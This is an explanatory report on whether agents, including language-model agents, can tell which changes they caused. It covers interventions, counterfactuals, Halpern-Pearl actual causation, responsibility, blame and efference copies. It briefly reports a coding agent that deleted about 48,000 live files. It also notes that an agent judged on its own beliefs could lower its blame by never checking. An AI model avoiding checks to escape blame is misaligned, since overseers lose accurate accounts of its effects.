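# Do agents know which changes in the world they themselves caused?

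## What it would mean for an agent to know what it caused

Causal self-attribution is an agent's judgement about whether its own action produced a given change in the world. People make such judgements all day, mostly without noticing. Someone who presses a switch and sees a lamp come on concludes that they turned it on, but would look for another explanation if the lamp came on while they were across the room from the switch. Artificial agents face the same problem, and it is harder than in the lamp example because the world keeps changing while they act, and much of what they see afterwards would have happened anyway.

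An agent, in the broad sense, is anything that repeatedly takes in observations and chooses actions. Its environment is whatever it observes and acts on, and the state is the environment's condition at a given moment. The policy is the rule, usually learned, that the agent uses to choose actions. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) sets out the standard mathematical treatment, in which the policy assigns a probability to each action in each state, and a transition function then gives the probability of each next state. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions from one run.

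A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a command line, a browser or a file system. *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) describes an agent as "An LLM [large language model] in a loop with an objective". *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent built for the design program Figma that works in such a loop. The model reasons about what to do and picks one of 38 operations, the software carries it out on the canvas, and another module compares the canvas before and after. The cycle repeats up to ten times.

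### A missing file

Suppose such an agent is tidying a shared folder. It writes a clean-up script and runs it. Meanwhile, a colleague's sync program is copying, renaming and deleting files in the same folder to keep it matched to a laptop. When both have finished, a budget spreadsheet is gone. The agent's trajectory contains a folder listing that includes the spreadsheet, then the command that ran the script, then a listing without the spreadsheet. Did the agent remove it?

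The order of events alone does not show whether the agent's script caused the loss. As a first definition, a change is self-caused if it would not have happened, or would have happened differently, had the agent acted otherwise. Cases in which two causes would each have been enough need a finer definition. A change is exogenous if it happens whatever the agent does. A change can be self-caused even when another program carries it out. If the sync program deletes the spreadsheet at noon because the colleague deleted it on the laptop, the loss is exogenous. But if it deletes the spreadsheet because the agent's script had renamed a folder, the agent caused the loss.

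Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the notion a formal definition. Split the state into two parts, x and e, and let a be the agent's action and a prime mark the next moment. The part x is exogenous if the transition probabilities factor as

P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(e′ | e, x, a).

The action a does not appear in the first factor, so it has no effect on x, though x can still influence e. In the paper's example, an agent adjusts the settings of a mobile phone network to keep down the number of customers with poor bandwidth, while the number, location and behaviour of the customers vary for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions, such as news events and traffic accidents.

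Distinguishing the changes an agent caused from those it didn't matters for avoiding side effects, which are changes the agent causes that its task did not call for. It also matters for learning because, as Dietterich and colleagues point out, a learner needs many trials to average away the part of its reward that it did not influence. The distinction matters for blame too. An experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) split an AI system into a language model that planned and a module that executed. Participants in the medium-agency condition judged the executing module more causal and more blameworthy than either the language model or the human. Finally, people can trust an agent's report of its work only as far as the agent understands what it did.

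The obvious remedy for the missing spreadsheet is a better log, because ordinary logs leave out some changes. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, automatically keeps snapshots so that users can undo its edits. According to Anthropic, the snapshots cover only changes made with the agent's file-editing tools. They leave out changes made by shell commands, and normally also manual edits and edits from concurrent sessions. In the shared folder, they would miss both possible causes of the spreadsheet's disappearance. Anthropic presents the feature as a way to recover quickly and recommends using version control alongside it. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) points out that without versions, an agent can overwrite, move or delete files and leave no durable record for anyone to review.

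Version numbers help agents a good deal in detecting changes they didn't make. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), several agents edit one set of files, and each keeps the version number of every file it has read. If the number is higher when the agent goes to write, another agent has written to the file since. The first version of the Figma agent tracked changes to the canvas as a whole, without separating its own from the designer's, so it sometimes reverted or misread what the designer had just done. Designers who ran into this stopped intervening while the agent worked. Son and colleagues then built a second version with a module that separates the agent's actions from the user's and summarises each.

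Yet even a perfect log of who did what would not be enough to establish what the agent caused. It would record which program issued the delete command, but determining whether the spreadsheet would still be there if the agent had left the folder alone also requires some assumption about how the two programs affect each other.

### Observing an action and intervening

A second, numerical example shows how a complete and accurate log can mislead. An agent looks after a server and restarts it exactly when there is an alert, which happens on half of all days. After an alert, the service recovers 90% of the time, whether or not anyone restarts the server. On other days there is nothing to recover from.

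Over 200 days the log will show about 100 restarts, 90 of them followed by recovery, and 100 days with neither a restart nor a recovery. An agent that estimates its own usefulness from this log finds

P(recovery | restart) = 0.9 and P(recovery | no restart) = 0.

It looks like a splendid policy. The vertical bar, however, means "given that one observes". To find out what restarting does, one has to ask what would happen if something outside the system set the restart, with no regard to the alert. Setting a variable in this way is an intervention, written do(restart). Half of the days would still be alert days, and these would still recover nine times in ten, so

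P(recovery | do(restart)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45,

and the sum for do(no restart) comes out exactly the same. Restarting has no effect on the chance of recovery.

The 0.9 in the log is correct, but it doesn't measure the agent's influence. In the log, a restart indicates that there was an alert, and recovery is possible only on days with an alert. Statisticians call the alert a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome. An intervention removes the link from alert to restart, so a restart no longer indicates that there was an alert.

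Even a more careful agent could not avoid the mistake by looking only at the alert days in this log. The log contains a restart on every one of them, so there is no alert day without a restart for comparison. The log would be identical for a second server on which restarts really are the cure, where the service recovers after an alert 90% of the time with a restart and never without one.

| Probability of recovery | Restart is useless | Restart is the cure |
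|---|---|---|
| On days when the log shows a restart | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| On days when the log shows no restart | 0 | 0 |
| If someone forces a restart every day | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| If someone prevents restarts every day | 0.45 | 0 |

Only the last row differs, and nothing the agent has observed bears on it. More days of the same policy would not help. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) states the general rule behind this example, which is that statistical data alone cannot answer questions about interventions. The agent needs either an assumption about what causes what or a different kind of data. It could toss a coin on alert days and restart only on heads. The first server would recover about 90% of the time with or without a restart, while the second would recover about 90% of the time with a restart and never without one. The drawback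 is that every tails on the second server would mean an outage.

A model can make the same mistake in the middle of acting, long before anybody analyses a log. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, showed this for sequence models, the family to which language models belong, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence. Their example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, each arrangement equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the right box. A model that learns from recordings of the expert, without seeing the arrangement, correctly concludes that whichever box the expert opens will hold the prize. Now let the model choose. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it then treats its own pick as it treated the expert's, the pick becomes evidence about the arrangement, and the model predicts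 the prize with certainty whichever box it took. Treating the pick as an intervention gives

P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½,

which is right. Their moral is that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects."

The error arises only when the arrangement is hidden from the model, because if the model can see it before choosing, observing and intervening give the same prediction. Ortega and colleagues also note that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial from rewards, escapes this error because its mathematics treats the action as a choice from outside the model, never as evidence. The correct calculation also requires knowing which way the causes run. If opening a box determined where the prize went, picking box 1 really would make it certain that the prize was there.

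### The outcome nobody sees

The restart calculation is about days in general, whereas the question about the missing spreadsheet is about one file on one afternoon. Given that the script ran and the spreadsheet is gone, would the spreadsheet still be there if the script had not run? This question is counterfactual, meaning that it is about what would have happened in the same situation if one thing had been different. It bears on the actual cause, which is the event that produced this outcome on this occasion, rather than the kind of event that tends to produce such outcomes.

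The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged these questions as a ladder. The lowest rung, association, covers how often files are missing on days when the script has run. The second, intervention, covers how often files would go missing if one ran the script. The top rung covers counterfactuals. According to *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), each step up requires strictly stronger assumptions or data.

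Even a randomised experiment can leave the last step unsettled, because it measures average effects. Suppose the coin-tossing experiment on the first server shows that 90% of alert days end in recovery, with or without a restart. Perhaps the restart never changes the outcome. Or perhaps 80% of alert days recover either way, 10% recover only with a restart, and 10% recover only without one. Both possibilities give the same averages. In the second, some of the agent's restarts caused a recovery and others prevented one, but the experiment can't show which, however many times it is repeated.

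It is hard to know what an agent caused because each occasion happens only once. The script either ran at three o'clock or it did not, so only one of the two outcomes can be observed. *Causal Inference in Educational Systems* (2021) states that the counterfactual outcome is always unobserved. Any claim about that outcome must therefore rest on something other than direct observation.

One source of the counterfactual is a model of how the world works. Maran and colleagues describe a reservoir whose level tomorrow equals its level today, plus the natural inflow, minus the water that the operator releases. If the inflow was 8 units, the release was 3 and the level rose by 5, then without the release it would have risen by 8. This calculation is valid if the equation holds and someone measured the inflow. For the spreadsheet, the equivalent is to read the script and check whether its rules cover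 a file with that name in that location. Such a model can be wrong. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, a coding agent that was rebuilding a test environment in 2026 mistook junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere, for ordinary folders. It followed them to live working files and deleted about 48,000 of those files in under two minutes. An agent with that model of the disk would have wrongly predicted that its clean-up could not touch the live files.

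One alternative is to restore the folder from a backup and replay the afternoon twice, once with the script and once without it. The replay without the script comes close to showing what would have happened if the sync program behaves as it did the first time, which depends on timing and on what was on the laptop. Another alternative is to look at similar folders where the sync program ran and no script did. If spreadsheets vanished from those too, it becomes doubtful that the agent caused the loss, though only to the extent that the folders are alike.

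### Three senses of "know"

Suppose the script did delete the spreadsheet. The agent could know this in at least three different senses, and it can know it in one sense without knowing it in the others.

In the first sense, the agent uses the fact that it acted to make predictions. After running the script, it expects the spreadsheet to be missing and does not try to open it. In the second sense, researchers can read the fact from the agent's internal state. They test for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recover information from the numbers inside the network. In the third sense, the agent can report the fact. When asked what happened to the spreadsheet, it answers that its script deleted it.

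The evidence so far is that how well information can be read from a model's internal activity and how consistently the model acts on it often do not go together. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small language model, in a grid where it had to fetch a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. The study compared what probes could read from the model with what it did, over 3,194 decisions. Before the model had reasoned about its move, the probes could tell without error whether it held the key and whether the door was open. After it had reasoned, the probes did worse, and their accuracy in naming its exact position, for example, fell from 34.8% to 13.1%, yet its moves fitted the decoded beliefs better. Editing the internal activity, even where the probes could read it well, gave only limited control over the next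 move.

In three cases that Okcu and colleagues single out, the model also acted against its own report, correctly answering that a direction was blocked and then walking into the wall. These selected examples show that this can happen but not how often, especially since the researchers questioned the model separately from the decision itself. The beliefs involved were all about walls, keys and doors, but a similar mismatch can occur with beliefs about an agent's own actions. Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, found that a tiny network could account for its own actions in its predictions even though a probe could barely detect from its state that it had recently acted.

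The third sense is complicated for a language-model agent because it usually has its trajectory in front of it as text. When asked about the spreadsheet, it can look up the command, read the two listings and infer that the script was responsible. That answer may well be correct, but it rests on the same evidence any outsider would have and has the same gaps, including the unrecorded shell commands and the unmonitored sync program.

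## When an action counts as a cause, and how much blame follows

So far, this report has counted a change as self-caused if it would not have happened, or not in that way, had the agent acted otherwise. David Hume wrote in 1748 of cause and effect that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Courts use the same idea in the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have occurred but for the act. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes two kinds of case in which the test gives the wrong answer, and both can arise in the shared folder.

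### Two throwers and one bottle

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Both aim perfectly, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later. By the but-for test, neither throw caused the bottle to break, even though Suzy's rock shattered it. Philosophers call this preemption, because one potential cause takes effect before another can.

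In overdetermination, two sufficient causes operate at once. For example, an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest just as lightning strikes, and either would have been enough to burn the forest down. Removing just one of them would not have prevented the fire, so by the but-for test, neither caused it.

Suppose the colleague deleted the budget spreadsheet from the laptop in the morning. The agent's script deletes the shared copy at three o'clock, five minutes before the sync program would have deleted it. This is preemption, with the script in Suzy's role. For overdetermination, suppose instead that the two programs only mark files as unwanted, and a nightly job removes every file with at least one mark. If both programs have marked the spreadsheet, either mark alone would have been enough to remove it. An agent that applied the but-for test to itself would conclude in both cases that it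 did not cause the loss.

The words "or not in that way" make the test too broad. They do count the script as a cause, since without it the spreadsheet would have vanished five minutes later and through another program. But if the agent had only renamed the spreadsheet before the sync program deleted it, the file would also have vanished in a slightly different way because of the agent, and nobody would say that the agent had lost it.

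### Holding the facts fixed

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 to handle such cases, and revised it in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) revised it again, making it simpler. The definition needs a causal model and a context. The model is a list of variables, with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of the others. The context settles everything the model takes as given, such as Suzy and Billy both deciding to throw. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and recalculating the other variables.

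A candidate cause X = x, which may consist of several events, is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions.

- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually happened.
- **AC2.** There is another value x′, and a set W of variables (possibly empty), such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ while every variable in W kept its actual value w. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of X = x meets AC1 and AC2.

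AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, if throwing a rock caused the breakage, so did throwing a rock and sneezing. AC2 is the main condition. It extends the but-for test by allowing a set of facts, W, to be held fixed, but only at their actual values. When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so any single event that passes that test is also an actual cause. Earlier versions of the definition also allowed facts to be held at values that never occurred, which produced a series of odd verdicts.

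Halpern applies the definition to the bottle example using five variables: whether Suzy throws, whether Billy throws, whether each rock hits the intact bottle, and whether the bottle shatters. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's has not hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

| | Suzy throws | Billy throws | Suzy's rock hits | Billy's rock hits | Bottle shatters |
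|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| No throw by Suzy | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| No throw by Suzy, Billy's miss frozen | no | yes | no | no | no |
| No throw by Billy | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

The third row shows that Suzy's throw meets AC2. Billy's throw does not, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whatever he does, and the bottle still breaks when other facts are held as they actually were. So of the two throws, only Suzy's is a cause.

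The same equations describe the case where the script deletes the spreadsheet before the sync program can. If we remove the script but hold fixed the fact that the sync program did not delete the spreadsheet, the spreadsheet survives. The script therefore caused the loss, even though the file would have been gone by ten past three anyway.

In the nightly job example, by contrast, removing the agent's mark alone does not save the file, and freezing the other mark only keeps it there. The file survives only if both marks are removed, so the cause is the pair of marks, and each mark is part of that cause. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in this sense. We can now define a self-caused change more precisely as one for which the agent's action was an actual cause or part of one.

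This method is open to question because one has to accept the world in the third row of the table as a legitimate test. In that world, Billy throws with perfect aim and nothing is in the way, but his rock does not hit. Halpern's defence is that people who blame Suzy do point to what actually happened, which is that her rock hit and Billy's didn't.

The verdict also depends on the model. If the model has variables only for the two throws and the bottle, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable, and the case looks just like the match and the lightning. Similarly, in the folder example, the agent cannot tell its own deletion from a redundant mark unless it knows which program issued the delete command. Halpern adds in an earlier review that there isn't always one right model, and that many disputes about causes are really disputes about models.

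### The poison and the antidote

Freezing facts is riskier when one of them is another agent's decision. Halpern reports a case in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there, to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. If we freeze the poison and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival, even though the assassin would not have added poison without it. Halpern's remedy excludes test worlds that are less normal than the actual one. This rules out the world where the assassin poisons coffee with no antidote, because that contradicts the story.

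*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives a case that that remedy does not handle. A bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine, and an assassin sees which one and poisons the other. The bodyguard chooses the water, so the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies. If the poison is held fixed in the wine and the antidote is moved there too, the victim lives, so by the modified definition the bodyguard's choice of the water caused the death. Yet the bodyguard had no control over the outcome, because the assassin would have switched drinks.

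Appealing to normality makes things worse here. Given what the assassin wants, worlds in which the poison and antidote end up in the same drink are less normal, but they are the only worlds in which the victim lives. If we exclude them, nothing counts as a cause of the death, not even the poisoning.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that a good definition should satisfy two further conditions. One, Counterfactual Eligibility, allows an action to be part of a cause only if the agent who took it would have had the same information in the test world as in the actual one. In their example, an assassin has two chances to poison a glass of water and always takes a chance unless the water is already poisoned. He poisons it the first time and leaves it alone the second time. Undoing only the first act would not save the victim, because the assassin would then use his second chance. By the but-for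 test, the cause of death is therefore poisoning the water and later leaving it alone, taken together. But it is absurd to blame the death on leaving the water alone. Counterfactual Eligibility excludes that action from the cause because the assassin took it knowing the water was already poisoned, and in the test world it would not be.

The other condition, Actual Cause-Witness Minimality, deals with the water and the wine. It applies to all the actions in the supposed cause, together with those one has to fix to test it. No smaller set of these actions may contain a cause with its own test. Testing the bodyguard's choice involves two actions, placing the antidote and placing the poison. Changing the poison alone would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice does not count as a cause.

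Their own definition builds in both conditions. It starts from a smallest set of actions that, if changed, would have averted the outcome. An action in the set is part of the cause if the agent would still have had the same information when choosing it, and any other action in the set is only a condition of the test. In the wine case, the smallest set contains just the poisoning, and the assassin would still have known where the antidote was, so he alone caused the death. The same reasoning would clear a cautious agent that locks one of two folders in full view of an intruder, who then wipes the other.

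To see how often the difference matters, Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids. In most games with 12 actions, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition violated Counterfactual Eligibility for at least two actions, and the but-for test violated it for at least three. Correcting for violations of both conditions changed the players' degrees of responsibility, a measure explained below, and the maximum total change ranged from 50% to 112% depending on the method. The counts measure how far the definitions disagree in one game whose causal model the researchers knew completely, but they are not independent evidence of which definition is right.

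*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) takes another approach, which works directly on a sequence of actions. It builds on a framework where the primary cause of an effect is the action that made it true, provided that no later action undid it. In the paper's example, the cooling system of a power plant fails, someone repairs it, and it fails again. The second failure is the primary cause of the system's being down. The repair is an indirect cause, since a system that is already down cannot fail. The paper verifies primary causes with a but-for test that removes the action together with any others it preempted. If we remove both the script's deletion at three and the sync program's at five past, the spreadsheet is still there. This approach suits an agent reading its own trajectory, because it only has to find the last step at which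 the file went from present to missing, as long as the trajectory contains that step.

### Failing to act

Suppose that the script deleted the spreadsheet and nobody has a backup. To test whether the agent's failure to back up the file was also a cause of the permanent loss, we can add a variable for whether the agent made a copy. If it had, the colleague could have recovered the file, so the omission passes the but-for test, alongside the deletion. But the colleague's failure to make a copy also passes, as does that of anyone else with access to the folder.

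One can limit such causes by choosing which variables to include in the model. Halpern's review compares this with the legal distinction between causes and conditions. People don't list oxygen as a cause of a forest fire unless the air is thin, as on Mount Everest, and if a model has no variable for oxygen, oxygen cannot be a cause in it. A more principled approach is to ask whether the world without the omission is at least as normal as the actual one. If the agent's job included making a copy before a bulk deletion, a world in which it made the copy meets this test, so its omission counts as a cause. A passing stranger's failure to back up the spreadsheet does not count, because a world in which strangers back up other people's spreadsheets is much less normal than ours.

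Lagnado and Gerstenberg's *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility* discusses a real case in which someone failed to vote. In 2012 Robert McDonald tied with his opponent at 669 votes in a city council election in Walton, Kentucky. His wife had not voted. Ten minutes before the polls closed, she had asked him whether she should hurry over, and he had said he didn't think one vote would matter. If she had voted for him, he would have won. The paper distinguishes her causal responsibility, which depends on the difference her omission made, from her role responsibility, which depends on what people could expect of her beforehand. Her omission was causally decisive, but nobody had expected a tie, and she had good reasons for staying at home.

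Whether the agent's failure to make a backup counts as a cause of the lost file depends on the agent's role. If its instructions were to keep the folder safe, or if copying before deleting is standard practice, the file was lost partly because the agent made no backup. If its task was to format some slides, its omission counts no more than the stranger's. But what people expect can differ from what duty requires. Lagnado and Gerstenberg point out that a parent known to be incompetent still has a duty to look after the children. Likewise, an agent that habitually skips its backups is no less at fault when it skips another.

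### Shares of responsibility

Each of these definitions makes an action a cause, part of a cause or neither, and that leaves out something people care about. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, compare an election that a candidate wins 11–0 with one that the same candidate wins 6–5. By the 2001 definition every vote for the winner is a cause of the victory in both, yet each voter seems to bear less responsibility for the landslide. They define the degree of responsibility of an action for an outcome as

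1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that action alone. If the action is not a cause, its degree is 0.

At 6–5, any one of the six in the majority can overturn the result by switching sides. No other vote has to change, so k = 0 and each of the six has responsibility 1. The five on the losing side have responsibility 0. At 11–0, five others must switch, making the count 6–5, before one more voter's switch can change the winner. If only four others switched, the count would be 7–4, and one more switch would make it 6–5 with the same winner. So k = 5, and each of the eleven has responsibility 1/6.

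These calculations change votes to values they never had, which the 2001 definition allows and the modified one forbids. The modified definition still gives each vote a responsibility of 1/6, because the smallest set of votes whose reversal would change the winner is any six of the eleven, and each vote is one of six in such a set. In the nightly job, an agent whose mark was one of two has responsibility 1/2, which would fall to 1/5 if the file had five marks.

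In cases of preemption, the degree of responsibility depends on which possible worlds one accepts. Suzy's responsibility for the bottle breaking is 1 if one accepts the world in which Billy throws and misses for no reason. If one rules that world out, her throw is decisive only if Billy's is changed, and her responsibility falls to 1/2. The script that acted before the sync program has responsibility 1 or 1/2 for the same reason.

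Triantafyllou and colleagues found a further weakness, which matters for agents that try again after a failure. The assassin with two chances to poison the water has responsibility 1/2, because his first poisoning is decisive only if the second is ruled out. An assassin who would have tried only once has responsibility 1, so having a backup plan halves an assassin's responsibility for the murder. They correct this by leaving out of the count any of the agent's own actions that the test holds fixed, which gives 1 in both cases.

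People's judgments of responsibility depend partly on how close someone came to being decisive. In one experiment that Lagnado and Gerstenberg report, participants judged contestants in an imaginary game show. Each contestant had to click a moving dot often enough, and the teams differed in which players had to succeed for the team to win. Participants held a player more responsible the fewer changes it would have taken to make that player decisive, as the formula predicts. They also held a player more responsible the more the team had needed that player from the start. A weighted sum of the two factors accounted for 81% of the variation in 36 judgments.

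### Blame depends on what the agent believed

Responsibility in this sense takes the facts as known. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the responsibility that the agent should expect, given what it believed before it acted:

blame = Σ P(s) × (responsibility of the action in s),

where the sum runs over every situation s that the agent considered possible. Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, one of whom has live bullets, though none of them knows which. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. The one with live bullets has responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10.

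Now let the agent give a probability of 10% to the folder's being shared. If the folder is shared, the script will destroy a colleague's spreadsheet and bear full responsibility for it. If it is not, no colleague will lose anything. The agent's degree of blame for the colleague's loss is therefore

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

Suppose the agent also thinks that, if the folder is shared, there is an even chance that another program has marked the same file for the nightly job. Then its expected responsibility in a shared folder is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × ½ = 0.75, and its overall blame is 0.075. The blame is the same whether or not the folder turns out to be shared, because it measures the risk the agent knowingly took. Chockler and Halpern use blame as a technical quantity and deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, both of which they think a moral judgement needs.

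Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, bring in the alternatives. They compare the action a with another action a′ that the agent could have taken, and ask how much more likely a made the bad outcome φ:

δ(a, a′) = max(0, P(φ | do(a)) − P(φ | do(a′))).

They then reduce this figure if a′ would have cost more than a. If c is the cost of an action, and N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, the blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is

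δ(a, a′) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N.

The overall blameworthiness of a is the largest value given by any alternative. The definition includes cost to handle cases like Bob's. Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and he did nothing. His inaction raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but few people would blame him. The size of N is a matter of judgement, and the larger it is, the less cost reduces blame.

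Suppose N is 100 and the agent could have looked up who uses the folder before running the script, at an extra cost of 1. Running the script without checking has a 10% chance of destroying a colleague's file, and checking first removes that risk. The agent's blameworthiness is then 0.1 × 99/100 = 0.099. If the only safe alternative had been to examine ten thousand files one by one, at an extra cost of 80, its blameworthiness would be 0.1 × 20/100 = 0.02.

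This measure differs sharply from the degree of blame when something else would probably have done the damage anyway. Suppose the agent believes that, if the folder is shared, a faulty sync program has a 90% chance of destroying the spreadsheet whatever the agent does. The chance of loss is then 0.10 with the script and 0.09 without it, so δ is only 0.01. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate the problem with a fishery. If each fisherman justifiably expects the others to overfish, each has very low blameworthiness for the collapse of the stocks, but the fishermen as a group have a degree of blameworthiness close to 1.

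Intention is separate from causation and blame. Roughly, by their definition, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have taken the action if the action had no effect on that outcome. The clean-up agent would still have run its script if the script had posed no danger to the spreadsheet, so it did not intend the loss, though it may be blameworthy for it.

### The excuse of ignorance

If we apply both measures to the agent's own beliefs, an agent that assigned zero probability to the folder being shared has a degree of blame of zero, even though it caused the loss and its responsibility is 1. The same is true of every other effect it failed to foresee, so an agent with no understanding of its effects seems to be to blame for none of them. Chockler and Halpern accept this in some cases. A child who pokes at the trigger of a gun out of curiosity, without knowing that this might kill someone,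 is responsible for the death but may not be to blame for it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not accept ignorance as an excuse for a doctor who prescribes a drug to a patient with high blood pressure, who then dies, when the drug's danger to such patients is well documented. The doctor's blame is zero if we judge by what the doctor believed. But a lawyer would answer that the doctor should have known of the danger and should have taken the patient's blood pressure. The blame is high if we judge by what the doctor would then have believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say the same of a driver who has had several beers and thinks an accident unlikely. Likewise, if the agent could have run one command to see who else used the folder, it should have assigned probability 1 to the folder being shared, and its blame is also 1.

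The weak point of this reply is the word "should", since the formulas can be used with any beliefs and don't determine which ones to use. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have used the beliefs an agent had before acting, those it ought to have had, and those it has afterwards. The choice can change the answer a lot. In one of their examples, a farmer's spraying raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs $300. Before anyone falls ill, the expected damage from spraying is $30. Once the neighbour has a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that the spraying was responsible, because 20 of every 30 people who catch a cold would have caught it anyway, so the expected damage from spraying rises to $100.

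We can fault the agent with a 10% suspicion using only its own beliefs. It chose not to look, even though it believed that looking would take little effort and remove the whole risk. An agent that never suspected anything is harder to fault because, given its beliefs, it had no reason to look. We can fault it only by appealing to what an agent in its position could have found out. Lagnado and Gerstenberg, drawing on a taxonomy by the philosopher Nicole Vincent, treat the capacity to understand and carry out a role as a precondition for having that role.

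Ignorance is therefore a good excuse if the agent could not have found out, or if finding out would have taken time or effort out of proportion to the risk, but a poor one if the agent could have listed the folder's users in a second. Agents also shouldn't be scored on their own beliefs alone, because an agent could then improve its score by never checking.

### Does causation come in degrees?

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* that one event is never more of a cause of a particular outcome than another. If so, all these fractions may rest on a mistake. People who disagree usually say that we need degrees of causation to justify holding some people more responsible than others. Baron and colleagues reply that whatever is supposed to make one action "more of a cause", whether it was more necessary, more nearly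 sufficient or closer in time, can justify the difference in responsibility directly. Suppose that two people each pour ten litres of poison into a lake, and nearly all of one person's share evaporates. The other is more culpable because they caused more pollution, and there is no need to add that they were more of a cause of it.

They also argue that degrees of causation could not serve this purpose. Suppose one author of a paper has the idea it depends on, another puts in most of the hours, and a third writes most of the words. Each ranks first on a different measure, and no measure is right for every purpose. They say the measures can't be combined into an overall ranking either, citing the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining voters' rankings. According to the theorem, no method can handle every pattern of rankings, respect unanimity, compare two items without regard to a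 third, and avoid letting a single ranking decide everything, all at once.

Chockler and Halpern can grant much of this. In the definition they use, causation itself is all-or-nothing, and the fraction measures how many other things would have had to change for the action to become decisive. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the fraction. They also acknowledge that courts do not always divide responsibility this way. In American tort law, one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury. If two rocks hit a $100 bottle together and Billy has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy.

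The argument from Arrow's theorem is weaker than it looks. The theorem applies when the only information is the order in which each measure ranks the items. If the measures are numbers on fixed scales, a weighted sum meets all four requirements as Baron and colleagues word them, and Lagnado and Gerstenberg fitted such a sum to their participants' judgments. The weights still have to be chosen. Weights fitted to people's judgments describe how people share out responsibility but don't show that they are right to do so, and the right weights may change with the purpose. For example, the author who had the idea for the paper may deserve the most thanks, but may also deserve to do most of the rewriting because they did the least work.

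## Telling self-produced input from the rest

The definitions of actual cause start from a model of what affects what, but an agent has only its observations while acting, and these mix its own effects with everything else. Animals face this problem whenever they move. When a fly turns right, the scene slides left across its eyes, just as it would if the fly kept still and its surroundings turned left. Flies reflexively turn with moving surroundings, which helps them hold a course. If this reflex also responded to motion caused by the fly's own turns, the fly could hardly turn, because each turn would trigger a turn back.

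The biologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt published a solution in 1950. They tested whether the nervous system switches the reflex off whenever a fly moves of its own accord. They twisted a hoverfly's head upside down and fixed it there, which swapped left and right for its eyes. The fly ran in tight circles, though it should have walked normally if the reflex had been off.

Von Holst and Mittelstaedt concluded that the nervous system keeps a copy of each command it sends to the muscles, now called an efference copy, and uses it to cancel the sensation that the command will produce. Normally the two cancel completely and the reflex is not triggered. In the fly with the inverted head, the scene moves in the opposite direction to the one the copy predicts, so the two signals add together instead of cancelling, and the reflex drives the fly further into its turn.

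### Matching a sensation to a prediction

The comparator account applies this idea to people's sense that they are the ones acting. Raising an arm, for example, involves five steps.

1. The motor system sends a command a to the muscles.
2. It keeps an efference copy of the command.
3. A forward model, which has learned what commands usually lead to, uses the copy to predict the sensation, ŝ(a).
4. The actual sensation, s, arrives, and the brain compares it with the prediction.
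5. If s − ŝ(a) is close to zero, the person experiences the movement as their own. If it is large, they attribute the movement to something else.

According to *What makes us conscious of our own agency?*, the full theory has three comparisons that are used to control and learn movements, and one of them also produces the sense of agency. The account is appealing partly because the body needs these comparisons anyway.

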